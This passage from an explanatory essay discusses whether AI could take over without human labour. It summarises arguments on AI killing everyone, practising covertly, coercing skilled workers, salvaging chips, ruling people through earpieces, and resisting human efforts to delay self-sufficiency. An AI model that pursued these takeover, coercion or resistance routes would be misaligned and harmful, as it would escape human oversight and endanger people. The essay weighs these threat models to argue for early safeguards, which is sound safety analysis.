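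His calculation starts with AI that can already do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost, and he argues that such AI could also operate robots. He estimates how fast industry could grow after that point but gives no date for reaching it.

Binder also argues that a few jobs only people could do would not slow growth much. If people had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. But if the people were gone, that one task could stop production. An economy could therefore grow very fast and still fall short of adequacy.

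### What this means for catastrophic risk

An AI that killed everyone today would lose its electricity and, eventually, its chips. AI Impacts calls this a form of murder-suicide and considers several ways the AI might avoid it.

The AI might expect to learn the missing skills afterwards, but its future would then depend on abilities it had never tested. It could practise first, but people would notice an AI running its own chip plant or power grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its aims. Or it could force or persuade skilled workers to help until it could replace them, which would require the cooperation of many people in many countries.

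An AI might also manage without the whole supply chain at first. A few capable robots could keep a solar-powered data centre running and collect the chips that people had left behind. This would keep the AI running for years, which weakens any claim that it would fail within weeks. But it would still need robots good enough to do the repairs, and a working chip plant before the last salvaged chips failed.

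The argument does not apply to an AI that misjudges its own abilities or does not care whether it survives. AI Impacts acknowledges that the argument holds only for AI with long-term goals, though an AI without such goals would also have less reason to seize resources or kill everyone.

It also does not rule out a takeover in which people stay alive and do the physical work. Lee can imagine a society in which an AI makes all the important decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces follow its instructions. He thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, although he hopes nobody would accept it. Cotra concludes that developers should not wait for self-sufficient AI before putting safeguards in place.

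Such a takeover would be easier if the AI needed fewer human workers. Cotra guesses that keeping AI running currently takes tens of millions of people. An AI that relied on that many would be vulnerable to strikes, sabotage and refusal to work. If the number fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced or willing helpers would be enough. Cotra would like researchers to track this number.

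Cotra and Lee disagree about how few people would be needed if some work still required humans. Cotra suggests that millions of robots might need only thousands of people. Lee thinks the total would be far higher because the jobs are so spread out. If the chain had 10,000 sites and each needed one person on call at all hours, covering the 168 hours in a week with people who each worked 40 would take 4.2 people per site, or 42,000 in all, even if they spent nearly all their time waiting. The number would be lower if workers lived on site or robots could handle emergencies.

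As long as AI systems need human labour, people have leverage over them. Yamakawa suggests that humanity might delay self-sufficient AI to keep this leverage, but warns that systems that aim to survive might resist.

People could lose the same leverage over their own governments. Binder argues that rulers have had to take account of their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. A state with automated factories and weapons would need far fewer of both. This danger could arise even if no AI had aims of its own and thousands of people were still repairing the machines.
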